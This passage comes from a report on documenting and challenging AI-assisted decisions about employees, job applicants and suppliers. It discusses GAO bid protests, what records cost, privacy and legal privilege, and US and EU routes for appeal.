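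The evaluators also marked Amentum down because its training plan did not mention an intention to "upskill" the existing workforce, while giving General Dynamics credit for a plan that did. But Amentum used that word on the recording. GAO concluded that the agency had not shown it applied the same standard to both companies. It upheld the two protests and recommended that the agency evaluate the bids again, document the result properly and reimburse the protesters' costs.

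GAO did not find that either protester should have won. SOSi's protest succeeded because its one weakness had distinguished it from a winner with the same overall rating, and GAO could not tell who would have come first without that weakness. TRAX's protest had failed because the false finding about TRAX had little to do with the reasons for preferring its rival.

The recording was useful because the evaluators did not write it. Their report and their chair's statement during the dispute both repeated their conclusion, but neither was evidence that SOSi had said the words. A buyer who keeps only an AI summary of a bid has the same problem, even if she also keeps a careful note agreeing with the summary.

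### What records cost

Detailed records take time. In the earlier supplier example, the company dropped 242 flagged suppliers after visiting them, and recording those decisions at 20 minutes each would take about 81 hours. A sensible compromise is for the software to save its output, version and data automatically for every case, while people write full reasons only for decisions that are serious or hard to reverse.

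Records also create privacy risks. A full log of the attendance software would show who took medical leave and when, and a colleague could misuse, or a hacker could steal, each extra copy. An employer can reduce the risk by storing each sensitive document once and referring to it in other records, restricting who can open it, and deleting it when the retention period ends.

Managers and lawyers may worry that whatever a company writes down can become evidence against it in a lawsuit. Some companies try to limit this risk by having lawyers run their bias tests. In the Workday case, a judge refused in May 2026 to make the company hand over its bias-testing data, because its attorneys had selected the data and used the results in their legal work (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). But an employer that keeps its tests confidential will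 struggle to use them in its defence. A new Connecticut law allows courts to consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone alleges discrimination, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026).

Keeping few records is also risky, because a date and a signature are unlikely to meet an employer's burden of proof under California's No Robo Bosses Act. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers to document each review. A careful record can also win a case. If the food company's refusal reached court, its record would show that the buyer found the lawsuit error and disregarded it.

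The most persistent problem may be that records turn into routine text. The organisation can search for repeated wording, but staff can use a chatbot to reword the same empty reason each time. Checking a few randomly chosen records against the sources they cite is more effective. If a carton maker's record cites late deliveries, a reviewer can count them in the warehouse receipts, but a record that says only "all relevant factors considered" gives the reviewer nothing to check.

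### Routes for employees, applicants and suppliers

The right to challenge a decision depends heavily on who the person is and where she lives.

| Who objects | What they can find out | Where they can go | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of a private firm in California | That the employer relied primarily on software, and a description of her data, from July 2027 | The Labor Commissioner, or a court if she alleges discrimination | The act gives her no right to sue |
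| Job applicant in the United States | Usually little, unless scores turn out to be consumer reports | A civil rights agency or court | She may not know that software scored her |
| Employee or applicant in the EU | Her data, and an explanation if the decision was automated | The employer, a data protection authority or a court | Years of delay, and disputes over whether the decision was automated |
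| Company dropped by a private customer | Whatever its contract provides | A court, for breach of contract | No general right to reasons |
| Losing bidder for a US federal contract | The agency's evaluation of its bid, and more once a protest begins | The agency, GAO or the Court of Federal Claims | Short deadlines, and it must show that the error mattered |

Losing bidders can challenge an assessment in ways that few rejected job applicants can. SOSi, for example, was able to make an agency defend a single sentence in its evaluation before an outside reviewer. Bidders have this power because public money is at stake and a company competing for an $800 million contract can afford lawyers. But a job applicant has at least as much to lose relative to her means.

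Colorado's replacement AI law would narrow that gap. According to Sheppard, an employer whose technology materially influenced a rejection must explain within 30 days what part the technology played. On request, it must also let the applicant correct her data and obtain a meaningful human review. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court has suspended enforcement while it considers a challenge by xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

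A right to a procedure does not guarantee a better decision. In *McInerney v. Regents of University of California*, a man lost a job offer because of old drug convictions. A California appeal court held that judges could check whether the university had followed the required steps, but not whether it had weighed his record correctly (Legal 500's *California Courts Cannot Second-Guess The Outcome Of An Employer’s Individualized Assessment* (2026)). The case concerned a law on criminal records, not AI scores, but an applicant with a right to human review could meet the same limit, because the reviewer may read everything and still reject her.

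An organisation can offer more than the law requires by giving all three groups the same internal appeal. It would send the affected person or supplier the reasons for the decision and the data about them, and someone who took no part in the decision would consider their reply. The appeal has to come early enough to change the result. Once another candidate has started the job or another supplier has signed a contract, the organisation can correct the file but will rarely reverse the decision, so it is best to send applicants and suppliers their data before refusing them.
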